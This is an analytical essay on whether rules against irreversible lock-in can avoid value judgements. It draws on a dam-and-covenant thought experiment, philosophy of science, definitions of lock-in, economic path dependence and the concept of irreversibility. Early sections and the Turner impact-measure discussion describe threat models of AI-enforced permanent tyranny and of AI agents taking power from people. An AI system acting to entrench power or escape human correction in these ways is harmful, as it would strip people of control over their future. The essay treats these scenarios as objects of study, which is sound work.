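# Can the avoidance of irreversible lock-in be defined without value judgements?

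## What would a neutral rule against lock-in have to say?

A feature of the world is locked in when it has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The feature may be physical, like the course of a river, or social, like a constitution. Human extinction is an extreme case. In value lock-in, the locked-in feature is the values of whoever has the power to shape the future. Many writers on the long-term future want to prevent lock-in. An anti-lock-in rule is any rule or policy with that stated aim.

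People who worry about lock-in most fear a tyranny that nobody can end. Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, officials stopped obeying, or rivals grew strong. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could stop tyrannies from ending in these ways. A group with uncontested military and economic power could run its institutions with loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could also watch other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for other planets. The paper estimates that such an institution could feasibly last for at least millions of years, but it mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to try to create one.

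The other fear is that, even without a tyrant, a society could be sincerely wrong about morality, as many were about slavery, and might make its error permanent before anyone discovers it. Digital copies of a set of values need not degrade from one generation to the next. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme case in which the people or systems in charge could halt philosophy altogether, so that no new argument would change their original values. The paper also acknowledges that some stability is worth having, since liberal democracy would need it to survive in the long run.

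A neutral rule against lock-in is appealing because people disagree about what a good future looks like, and they might all support a rule that took no side. The people who write the rule may also be wrong about morality. If they put their own moral views into a lasting rule, they could lock in their mistakes, which is the kind of outcome the rule is meant to prevent.

A town that controls a river valley might have three choices. It can build a dam, which would flood the valley permanently. It can sign a permanent covenant that legally binds every later council to keep the valley free of dams. Or it can leave the matter open and vote again each year. Both the dam and the covenant are lock-ins under the definition above, because each permanently settles whether the valley will have a lake. But a conservationist may notice only the lock-in created by the dam, and a power company only the one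 created by the covenant.

### The blanks in the rule

Suppose the council adopts the rule "do nothing that locks in the future of the valley". Nobody could apply it without first specifying at least five things: which feature must stay changeable, for how long, who must be able to change it, by what means, and with how much money or effort.

The choice of feature alone can reverse the verdict on the town's options:

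| Feature that must stay changeable | The dam | The covenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the valley holds a lake | forbidden | forbidden |
| The farms, woods and wildlife of the valley floor | forbidden | allowed |
| The town's legal power to decide about the valley | allowed | forbidden |

The covenant bars only dams, so farmers may still plough up the woods or let their fields run wild. The dam floods the woods and fields, which removes those choices, but it doesn't change the council's legal powers. The council could still vote to open the sluices, though that might do the farms little good.

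Next, the rule has to say who must be able to make the change. If the national parliament can dissolve the covenant and the town cannot, the ban on dams is changeable for parliament and fixed for the town, so calling it "locked in" is incomplete without saying for whom. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution of this kind, whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. A dictatorship whose ruler can rewrite any law is not locked in for the ruler, though it may be for the ruler's subjects.

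A neutral rule would also have to specify which means of reversal count. A few people with explosives can remove a dam, and a town can break a covenant and risk a lawsuit. Very few legal arrangements lock anything in if unlawful means count, but a covenant seems about as hard to undo as a dam if the means must be lawful and peaceful.

Cost is harder to specify, because almost anything can be reversed by someone who will pay enough. If engineers could drain the lake, cart off the silt and replant the valley floor for forty years of the town's budget, whether the dam counts as irreversible would depend on a price ceiling, which the engineers can't set just by reporting the price.

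The rule would have to set two time limits. The first is how long a feature may stay fixed before it counts as locked in. A thirty-year covenant outlasts several councils, and a ninety-nine-year covenant outlasts nearly everyone who signed it. The second is how quickly a change must follow once people want it. If draining and replanting the valley took eighty years, the adults who voted for it would not live to farm there.

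A usable rule against lock-in has to be selective. A rule that everything must stay changeable, by everyone, by any means, without effort or expense, for ever, would avoid the need to select, but no town could obey it. Felling one old oak on the valley floor would break it, and so, presumably, would letting the oak die of age. Whoever writes the rule must therefore select on some ground, and the dispute is over whether facts can supply that ground.

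### Describing and approving

"Value judgement" has two meanings that are easily confused. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel separated them in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), in reply to critics who held that a value-free social science is impossible. His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is less able to keep its internal temperature constant. The normal number varies with the individual, its age and the altitude at which it lives, so an investigator has to use judgement in deciding whether a particular animal is anaemic. Nagel calls this a characterising value judgement, which estimates how far some recognised property is present in a given case. An investigator who adds that anaemia is undesirable is making an appraising value judgement, which expresses approval or disapproval.

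The value judgement depends on the factual one, but not the other way round. We must be able to establish that an animal is anaemic before we can regret it, but we can establish that it is anaemic without having a view on whether that is a pity.

Nagel's critics argued that a report on the concentration camps that gave the overt acts and the motives but was barred from using the word "cruel" would read as bitter satire. Nagel conceded that words like "cruel" and "mercenary" normally describe and evaluate at once, and that separating the two is often inconvenient, but he denied that it is impossible in principle. He also pointed out that physicists do the same thing when they call a pump inefficient or a platform unstable, and nobody concludes that physics cannot be impartial.

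"Lock-in" seems to be the same kind of term as "inefficient". Its descriptive core is precise enough, since one can ask how likely the valley is to still be under water in five hundred years. But it also sounds like a complaint, and the covenant's supporters would more likely say "protection". On Nagel's account, this tone is harmless as long as speakers can drop it when asked, and here they apparently can.

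That does not make an anti-lock-in rule free of appraisal, because saying "prevent this" expresses disapproval, which no purely descriptive sentence does. But the rule might need only one thin appraisal (roughly, that it is bad for people to be stuck), with characterising judgements supplying the rest. Nagel's treatment of means and ends gives this idea some support, since once someone has set an end, how to achieve it is a factual question. Whether a man could buy a car with a bank loan or a loan from friends is a factual matter, however much he dislikes owing his friends money. Likewise, "if the town wants to be able to farm the valley floor in a century, it must not build the dam" is a factual claim that even the dam's keenest supporter can accept.

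Deciding how sure one must be is a problem for the modest hope, as another of Nagel's examples shows. A manufacturer feeds a new batch of medicine to a hundred guinea pigs, and three become seriously ill. The experimenter must decide whether the batch is toxic or the three cases were due to chance. Passing a toxic batch may kill patients, while scrapping a safe one wastes money, and no decision rule makes both errors as rare as one likes. The experimenter therefore has to make an appraisal, deciding which error is worse, before using statistics to choose a rule. Nagel did not think all inquiry requires such an appraisal. A physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake beyond getting it right.

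The town is in the same position as the manufacturer. Suppose the engineers estimate a 70 per cent chance that the lake could never be drained. The council could wrongly treat the dam as reversible and lose the valley, or wrongly treat it as irreversible and give up cheap power unnecessarily. The engineers can avoid value judgements in their own report by stating only the probability, but the rule needs a threshold above which the dam counts as irreversible, and that threshold depends on how much the valley matters compared with the power.

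### Three ways of being neutral

"Neutral" is at least as hard to define as "value judgement". Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good life. *Liberal Neutrality*, an essay on that debate, notes that writers regularly distinguish limiting the reasons a state may give from requiring its policies to have neutral effects. It adds that interpretations in use are far more varied than most analyses recognise. It helps to test an anti-lock-in rule for three kinds of neutrality. A rule is neutral in content if it uses no evaluative terms, neutral in justification if its defence favours no contested view of the good, and neutral in effect if its results favour no such view.

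Neutrality of content is the easiest kind to achieve, since it only requires wording free of value judgements. "Do no lasting damage to the valley" fails, because "damage" means change for the worse. "Make no change to the water level that the town could not reverse within ten years for less than one year's budget" passes. So does "let no water stand above the church doorstep", which bans the dam without mentioning it. A neutrally worded rule can still favour one side because of what it restricts, so passing this test shows rather little.

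Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons given for a rule. If the council forbids the dam because wild rivers are sacred, it has taken a side. If it argues instead that the townspeople may learn more later and will want to be able to act on whatever they come to believe, it comes much closer to a reason everyone could share. Even so, a resident who thinks the valley is a trust from the dead, and not something to be decided by vote, will not accept it. *Neutrality, Political*, a short survey of the concept, raises the same difficulty in general form, noting that a principle of neutrality cannot require neutrality about all values if it rests on values such as equality or individual autonomy. Its defenders must distinguish principles of right, which the state may enforce, from conceptions of the good, between which it must not choose. The council's defence treats the freedom of later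 voters to decide as a principle of right, but the resident who believes in the trust regards it as one more contested conception of the good.

Neutrality of effect is the most demanding test, and any choice the council makes about the valley seems to fail it. Suppose the council bans both permanent choices. The valley then stays dry every year the ban is in force, which is what the covenant's supporters wanted. Suppose instead that the town can vote each year to build the dam. The dam's opponents must then win every vote, because a single loss is permanent. If the dam had a 5 per cent chance of winning each year, independent of earlier votes, the chance that the town would approve it within fifty years would be about 92 per cent. Which side benefits from leaving the matter open therefore depends on what may appear on the ballot.

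Results like this are one reason most defenders of political neutrality ask for neutral reasons rather than neutral results. The political theorist Alan Patten has proposed another reading, neutrality of treatment, under which a state is neutral when its institutions and policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. This might suit the town better than neutrality of effect, since it concerns how the council treats each camp, not whether they fare equally well. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as equal accommodation when one camp wants a lake and the other wants there never to be one.

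### The question as Turner put it

The problem also came up in work on AI safety. In 2018, Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed a formula that penalises an AI agent for changing its surroundings more than its task needs. Turner wanted a formula that did not depend on any particular human values. A commenter objected that an agent under this penalty would not save humanity from a natural disaster, because the rescue would itself be a large impact, and suggested that preventing a disaster belongs in a different class from causing one. Turner replied that this distinction did not look value-agnostic. The commenter thought it was, because one could derive it from a simple urge to keep the world basically as it used to be.

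Turner granted the point but said that an agent acting on that urge without limit would freeze the world. Its designers would therefore have to build in some way of avoiding lock-in, and this, he wrote, "seems value laden for any approach doing that". They would again face the full problem of what kinds of things can change and, even if they knew that, who can change them. He linked the question of who can make changes to a trade-off he had already met, between agents that stop other people from making changes and agents that get other people to make changes for them.

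Turner's two questions are the first two blanks in the town's rule. He made his claim in a passing reply in a long thread and gave no argument for the word "any". He later described *Towards a New Impact Measure* itself as a record of his "2018-thinking" that had not communicated its key insights well. The commenter replied that the two of them seemed to agree that the problem looked hard but shouldn't be dismissed as impossible. Since Turner's claim covers every approach, a single rule whose blanks could be filled with facts alone would refute it.

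## Do the definitions of lock-in in use avoid value judgements?

The quickest way to answer Turner would be to take a published definition of lock-in that contains only factual terms and adopt a rule to prevent whatever meets it. Facts alone would then determine what the rule forbade. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have published many definitions to try.

### Cannot change, or will not

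*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition, which treats lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain moment if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The feature can still change after it is locked in. If the valley town signed an unbreakable contract to build its dam eighty years later, the valley would stay dry for decades, but its future would be locked in on the day of signing.

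The uncertainty here is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats as random only what is effectively unpredictable, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Nobody can consult this observer, and people may disagree about which civilisations are "like ours", but a claim about what the observer would predict is still not a value judgement.

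Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined lock-in by what people are able to do: it happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it requires listing who has which options, which is often hard. Their example is beings created to dislike certain changes. Suppose a state entrusts its constitution to AI guardians designed never to want to amend it. The guardians have the necessary access and know the procedure, so in one sense they can amend it, but in another sense they can't, because they will never want to. Under Ord's definition, we have to choose between these senses before calling the constitution locked in. Defining lock-in by a forecast of what will happen avoids this choice, because the guardians will not amend the constitution whichever sense of "can" we use.

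*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that relying on a forecast has a drawback. Someone might rashly fix their current best guess about how society should look, while a thoughtful society might reflect for centuries, reach a settled view and remain willing to hear objections. The definition groups the two together if neither is likely to change course. One could try to separate them by asking whether each would change course on hearing a good argument. That question seems factual because it is about behaviour, but answering it requires someone to decide which arguments are good.

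Evaluation also enters the definition, because it covers only features that are at least somewhat "important". The word is hard to remove because, without it, the death of the last person who knows a folk song would be a lock-in event in the same sense as the founding of a world government. After that death, uncertainty about whether people will ever sing the song again falls to almost nothing. The paper's account of value lock-in contains a similar clause, under which value lock-in need not be permanent to be worth discussing, provided that it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

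### Bad futures

Ord's account is openly evaluative. Ord writes that humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These bad futures are extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives with little or no value.

He sorts the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, a minority imposes an enforced one on everyone else, and most people want a desired one. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia illustrates the undesired kind with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the rules, but the rules survive because nobody can safely be the first to break them.

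How many people want a given world is a factual question that a survey could answer if the inhabitants dared to reply honestly. But Ord asks this only about worlds he has already classed as nearly worthless, and people with different moral theories will class different worlds that way. The EA Forum entry gives two examples. To a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, a permanent world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries could be a dystopia, because far happier worlds had been attainable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a technologically advanced society in which nothing is conscious. Under many theories, that would be a catastrophe, but someone whose ethics centres on preventing suffering might disagree, since nobody there suffers. These people could all accept the rule "prevent unrecoverable dystopias"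 and still try to prevent different things.

### MacAskill's two attempts

Two definitions of value lock-in contain no evaluative terms. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defined it as an event that makes one value system, or one combination of several, last for an enormous stretch of time. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, took the term to mean a time when the values that control actions stop changing.

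MacAskill later came to think that "lock-in" was hard to define usefully. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he considers defining it as a state that society cannot escape. This misses what he regards as a central case, in which powerful people could change their minds about keeping society as it is but never do. He also considers "any state that persists with high probability". This includes things that nobody means by lock-in if read loosely, and leaves out a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust if read strictly. It also leaves out turning points. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but the identity of the winner might still affect everything that followed.

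He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but points out that it sets no clear threshold, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He therefore prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone without it, if it will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how valuable we should expect the future to be. Historians and forecasters could argue about the first two conditions without mentioning what they approve of, but not about the third, which concerns the value of the future.

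MacAskill includes the condition about value because he is answering people who believe that the effects of present actions wash out over time, with extinction as the only exception. He therefore has to show that other lasting effects matter too. He also uses value to measure how much the future is closed off. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Two people who agreed on every event of the coming century could still disagree about that figure if one of them thought all surviving civilisations were about equally good.

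Even the case of extinction requires a value judgement. The Forethought essay estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would someday settle this part of space if no intelligent species evolved again. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would mainly affect who lives here. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good human civilisation would be compared with its replacements.

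### The Great Wall of China

Formation Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of lock-in, defines a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. This may be the most minimal definition in print. Under it, the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza are locked in. The error bounds allow for small changes, such as some bricks having moved. The researcher sets the bounds case by case, asking whether we would still describe the thing as fundamentally the same.

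This definition is about as neutral as anyone could reasonably ask, but it also covers things nobody would found an organisation to prevent, such as a wall that lasts. Formation Research adds that it cares about features of human culture, particularly lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. One can measure persistence and spread, but "harmful" and "oppressive" express disapproval, as "cruel" did for Nagel's critics.

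*Here Are The Pathways*, a later post by the organisation's founder, includes some of that disapproval in its definition of lock-in as a situation in which a feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", becomes stable for centuries or longer. The founder concedes that this is a bit vague and suggests that MacAskill's persistent path-dependence might be more precise. That concept would not be more neutral, because it includes MacAskill's condition about the value of the future.

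### Two mathematical models

A mathematical model might seem to avoid loaded words. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the possibility that AI chatbots entrench what their users already believe. The model has N participants, one AI adviser and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each participant takes a measurement that contains some random error. The people then report their current estimates to the AI, which combines them and broadcasts the result, but they do not talk to one another. The parameter λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it.

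Double counting can keep the group from reaching the truth. A person gives the AI an estimate, the AI blends it into its answer, and the person takes that answer for independent confirmation. The AI adds up N − 1 reports, each weighted by λ₁, and each person weights the total by λ₂, so one round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, fresh measurements eventually bring everyone to the true number. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence outgrows anything that new measurements can add, and the probability that the group reaches the truth is zero. With a hundred people and one AI, this happens even when λ₁ and λ₂ are just above 0.1.

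Qiu and colleagues checked this result by running the model fifteen times at each of three settings. When the product was 0.9, the estimates converged on the truth. At exactly 1, they still tended towards the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run ended on a false number. The researchers then ran a simulation with opinions instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people with views on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an "authority" that these people consulted without knowing that it had taken its views from theirs. On all four topics, the group moved close to one end of the scale. This is suggestive, but a hundred copies of one language model may drift together for reasons that would not apply to a hundred people.

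Qiu and colleagues also looked at about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages turned downward at several of the dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the longer term, the variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5. They call their evidence preliminary.

The paper's formal section defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but its conclusion defines it as the entrenchment of confident *false* beliefs. The word "false" matters because the group also ends up unanimous and increasingly confident when the product is below 1, but in that case its belief is correct. In the number-guessing model, "false" is a factual term because a true answer exists by construction. It is much less clear what would make "population decline is a great thing" false. For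 questions with no objective answer, the paper refers instead to harmful beliefs, with slavery and racism as examples.

In the model, new measurements lose their influence on the group's belief when the product is above 1. One could therefore define lock-in without either adjective, as insensitivity to new evidence. An experimenter could test for this without knowing whether the belief was true.

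*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) presents a model with a value judgement in one of its assumptions. The model represents a person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point represents the "optimal" values, those that bring the most utility under current social conditions, and it drifts as conditions change. People move towards the optimum as they learn from experience, while their neighbours pull them towards the local average and a personal AI assistant pulls them back towards the values it recorded earlier.

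In this model, lock-in mostly means lagging behind. For a single user under steady drift, the size of the lag is

(α + λ) / (λw) × the speed of drift,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record of the user's values, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user trails the optimum by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant exerts no pull. By the definition at the start of this report, such a user isn't locked in at all, since the user's values keep moving.

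When neighbours' influence overwhelms individual learning, everyone's values converge on the average of the groups' optima. Tomašev and colleagues call this consensus "suboptimal for most or all sub-groups". If one group's optimum is +1 and the other's is −1, everyone ends up at 0, which suits neither group.

The paper says it makes no prescriptive ethical claims and notes that resisting some social processes may sometimes be a moral necessity. By itself, "optimal" here is like "inefficient" applied to a pump, since it means only "best fitted to the conditions, whatever they are". If conditions came to reward slaveholding, a stubborn abolitionist would count as maladapted. That is harmless as a description, but the paper also suggests that assistants should adapt to close the gap, which makes sense only if fitting the conditions has some value.

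### The keyboard dispute

Economists had argued over a similar problem decades earlier. In 1985 Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to show how a historical accident can lock in a technology. Typists learned QWERTY because the machines had it, so manufacturers kept making it. W. Brian Arthur used formal models to show that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, small early events can decide which technology wins, and the winner need not be the best one. Douglass North extended the idea to institutions and, as Tomašev and colleagues summarize him, argued that high transaction costs lock in inefficient arrangements.

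Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that economists were using "path dependence" for very different situations, which they sorted into three degrees. The valley town's path dependence is first-degree if the town stands on the east bank because a ferryman once settled there, and the west bank would have been no better. History decided the outcome, but nobody lost by it. The path dependence is second-degree if the founders built on land that later proved liable to flooding, which they could not have known. The townspeople regret the choice and cannot afford to move, but nobody made a mistake. It is third-degree only if a better site was known and affordable at the time and the founders still failed to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as an economic error.

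Their scheme takes account of what people could have known, so it partly recovers the distinction between a rash decision and a considered one, which *AGI and Lock-in* gives up. But it also needs a standard for what counts as a better site. Economists usually take that standard from people's own preferences, often measured by what they would pay. Using this standard is itself a choice about whose preferences count, and it leaves out anyone who cannot pay, such as people not yet born.

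Liebowitz and Margolis also denied that QWERTY was an error of this kind, arguing that there was only weak evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for the effect in laboratory markets and reported in 2009 that they had found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. Both sides agree that QWERTY has stayed in use for well over a century, but they disagree about whether it is worse than the alternatives.

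### Four cases

Four cases help to compare the definitions: human extinction, the Great Wall, a ban on slavery that nobody will ever repeal, and a worldwide tyranny that never ends, which Ord called "a world in chains" in an interview with Andy Fitch.

| Lock-in defined as | Extinction | The Great Wall | Permanent ban on slavery | Permanent tyranny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fall in uncertainty about an important feature | yes | only if the wall is important | yes | yes |
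| Key aspects almost impossible to change | yes | no | depends on who could repeal it | depends on whether the tyrant's own power to change it counts |
| An unrecoverable dystopia | no, a separate catastrophe | no | no | yes |
| A value system that persists | no | no | yes | yes, if the tyrant's values last |
| Persistent path-dependence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A feature that stays constant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
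| A constant feature that is harmful or oppressive | yes | no | no | yes |
| An entrenched belief | no | no | yes, if a shared belief sustains it | only if the subjects believe in it |
| An entrenched false belief | no | no | only if that belief is false | only if the subjects' belief is false |
| Values that lag behind social conditions | no | no | if conditions come to reward slavery | if conditions come to penalise the tyrant's values |
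| Third-degree path dependence | if people could have avoided it | no | no | if people could have avoided it |

Only the definition that counts any constant feature covers all four cases without qualification. Limiting the definition to values or beliefs excludes the wall, and applying that limit takes no value judgement, since anyone can tell a belief from a wall. But the reason for the limit is that values seem to matter more than walls, which is a value judgement.

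Separating the ban on slavery from the tyranny is harder. Three definitions do so completely or nearly, and they rely on the phrases "little or no value", "harmful or oppressive" and "a better choice". Definitions based on whether a belief is false, or whether values fit social conditions, may or may not separate the two cases, depending on which beliefs are false and which values society happens to reward.

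Ord's way of sorting dystopias suggests a factual substitute, namely whether the people living under an arrangement want it. Most people presumably want slavery to stay banned, and most subjects of a tyranny want it to end. But the Forethought essay argues that a future dictator could design the population to support the regime without needing surveillance. Such a tyranny would pass the test, and a ban on slavery would fail it if a majority wanted slaves some centuries from now. One could reply that support engineered by the dictator doesn't count, but that requires a view about which ways of coming to want something are legitimate. Insensitivity to evidence doesn't separate the cases either, because a ban that will stand whatever anyone discovers or argues is as insensitive as the tyrant.

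Lock-in can therefore be described without value judgements. An abolitionist and a slaveholder could agree on the forecast "This law will almost certainly still be in force in ten thousand years". But none of these definitions determines which lock-ins to prevent by facts alone. That does not prove Turner's claim about "any approach", because somebody may yet write a better definition. Still, anyone who turns the purely descriptive definition into a rule must either oppose the permanent ban on slavery as well as the permanent tyranny, or give a reason for exempting the ban.

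## Is irreversibility a plain fact?

One way to try to keep values out of the rule is to forbid irreversible changes instead of defining lock-in. Physics has a strict, value-free sense of "irreversible", but almost everything anyone does is irreversible in that sense.

A freezer can turn a melted ice cube back into ice, but it gives off heat that warms the kitchen, so the world as a whole doesn't return to its earlier state. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this. Every real process raises total entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale description. Uffink's *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* recounts Max Planck's argument that the law expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. A rule against irreversible change in this sense would stop the valley town from building the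 dam, signing the covenant, or even heating the room where the council votes.

### Which differences count

Physicists don't keep track of every difference between states either. Suppose a partition keeps a hundred gas molecules in the left half of a box, and someone removes it. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to distribute the molecules between the two halves, and only one puts them all on the left, so the gas will spread out and in practice never gather there again. But "all on the left" groups together countless exact positions and speeds, which is called coarse-graining. The molecules' equations of motion work equally well backwards in time. Roduner (2022) points out that a system can reach equilibrium by a reversible or an irreversible route, and that the resulting states are thermodynamically indistinguishable.

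Physicists group states of the gas by temperature and pressure because those quantities are measurable and predict what the gas will do. They don't have to judge which states are good. But the town can't use temperature and pressure to work out whether it could get its woods back. It has to decide whether a plantation of young oaks would be the same wood.

Suppose we sort states into groups and call a change irreversible if nobody can get back to any state in the original group. Merging groups can make an irreversible change reversible, but never the opposite, because a larger group is easier to get back into. Every change is irreversible if each exact state is its own group, and no change is irreversible if all states are in one group. A usable rule needs a grouping between these extremes, and physics doesn't determine which one.

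### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a debate about Turner's approach. In his example, a robot can kick a bucket of water into a pool or walk around it. If people only want a bucketful of water, someone can refill the bucket in a minute. If they want water with the same salt content, replacing it takes more work. If somebody treasures that very water, the loss is permanent, because its molecules are scattered through the pool. The physical event is the same in all three cases, and the physical facts don't determine which description of the water matters.

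Turner replied that his method, attainable utility preservation, hardly depends on literal reversibility. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The robot would walk around the bucket because kicking it would affect most of those goals, and the detour would lose little. The designers would not have to decide whether molecules matter. Turner wanted to prevent an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, who could otherwise still get the agent to do what they wanted.

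Armstrong answered that only human preferences distinguish the cases where a robot must kick over a bucket of water from those where it must not. An AI that refused every action that might be disastrous under some conceivable goal would never act. Another participant put the objection as a dilemma. A method that uses information about what people want is not independent of human values, but one that doesn't may give the same penalty for spilling worthless water as for treasured water. Turner called this summary cogent but thought the deeper disagreement was about what such a method needs to achieve.

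His reply seems a fair defence of the robot, since a method meant to prevent catastrophes can still succeed if it occasionally loses a bucket that someone treasures. It is less useful for defending an anti-lock-in rule, which has to specify which lasting losses to prevent. One could rewrite the rule to protect people's power instead of particular states of the world, but one would then have to specify whose power.

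### Irreversible harm

Governments have used the word "irreversible" for decades without settling whether irreversibility is a plain fact. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

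Scientists are not much more explicit. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles in which one of these concepts was important to the argument, and found that only about a quarter defined it. They conclude that "irreversible" is neutral in thermodynamics but has become a "thick" concept in environmental research, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, had already distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and asked whether each was purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The medical sense looks both descriptive and evaluative. Calling nerve damage irreversible seems to mean that the patient will never regain healthy functioning, and "healthy", unlike "hot", implies an evaluative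 standard.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) examines what environmentalists mean by "irreversible". He concedes that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. If the government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for something else that May, even if the government later removes the road. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it, and a narrow enough description makes any act irreversible. Sunstein also argues that permanence alone does not justify precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special protection. The change must at least be for the worse and reasonably large.

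He then separates two ideas. The first comes from economics and concerns flexibility. If loggers clear-cut an old redwood forest, nobody can later decide to keep it after learning what it was worth, so there is some value in waiting. This idea doesn't require anyone to say in advance that the forest is precious, only that people might come to think so. But economists also call spending irreversible if the spender can't recover the money, so the idea applies to both sides of most disputes. A power company that installs pollution controls can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A country that turns to nuclear power to slow climate change may create irreversible risks of a different kind. Sunstein concludes that the decision then depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

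The second idea comes from environmental ethics. People who mourn a lost species of tiger usually mean that it was unique and that neither money nor another animal can replace it. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable, since people routinely trade unique goods against other things. But whether a good has a substitute depends on what people value about it. If a wild river were rebuilt as an artificial watercourse, an angler might consider it restored, while someone who valued its natural origin would consider it gone. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) later described some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier situation, or because whatever can be done "is not enough". An engineer can report what would be restored, but deciding whether that is enough requires a judgement about what people are owed.

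American courts ran into the same difficulty. Some appeal courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and that judges should usually stop the project causing it. They made an exception where stopping the project would also do irreparable harm, for example where closing a logging road would stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side, though it added that environmental damage is often permanent or at least long-lasting.

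### Price, time and who sets the limit

We can avoid arguing over a yes-or-no label by measuring how hard a change is to reverse. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article written for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of leaving a state as one divided by the direct cost of returning to it. Dyeing a white cloth black has low reversibility because it is hard to make the cloth white again. If return is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. On this measure, halving the cost of draining the valley town's lake would double the reversibility of the dam.

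This formula has no threshold, but it still requires a description of the state being restored. The article's example is a developed Sequoia National Park, where the direct cost of going back includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and importing animals. Giant sequoias can live for 3,000 years, so replanting returns the park to its earlier state only if a seedling counts as the same as an ancient tree. Anyone who thinks it doesn't will put the cost at infinity.

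Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, makes this disagreement part of the measurement. He defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether anything can replace what was lost. Whether something can be replaced depends on how much weight one gives to its strict identity and how much to its function. The cost of revoking an action can measure how revocable it is only after somebody has fixed the degree of substitutability. The cost figure is therefore factual, but it depends on weights that cannot be looked up.

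In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) argue that a definition based on function can overlook things people value for their own sake, such as holy places. If Paris lost the Eiffel Tower and built a copy, some people would still think the tower was gone. In their view, a change is irreversible only for a particular party, which may be one person or all of humanity. The effects must be likely to outlast that party, and the party must be unable to acquire the means to undo them. The effects must also include the loss of something the party "has reason to consider" irreplaceable, or the creation of something it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. A 99-year lease of land to a foreign investor may therefore be irreversible for the Tanzanian smallholders who farmed the land but not for Tanzania.

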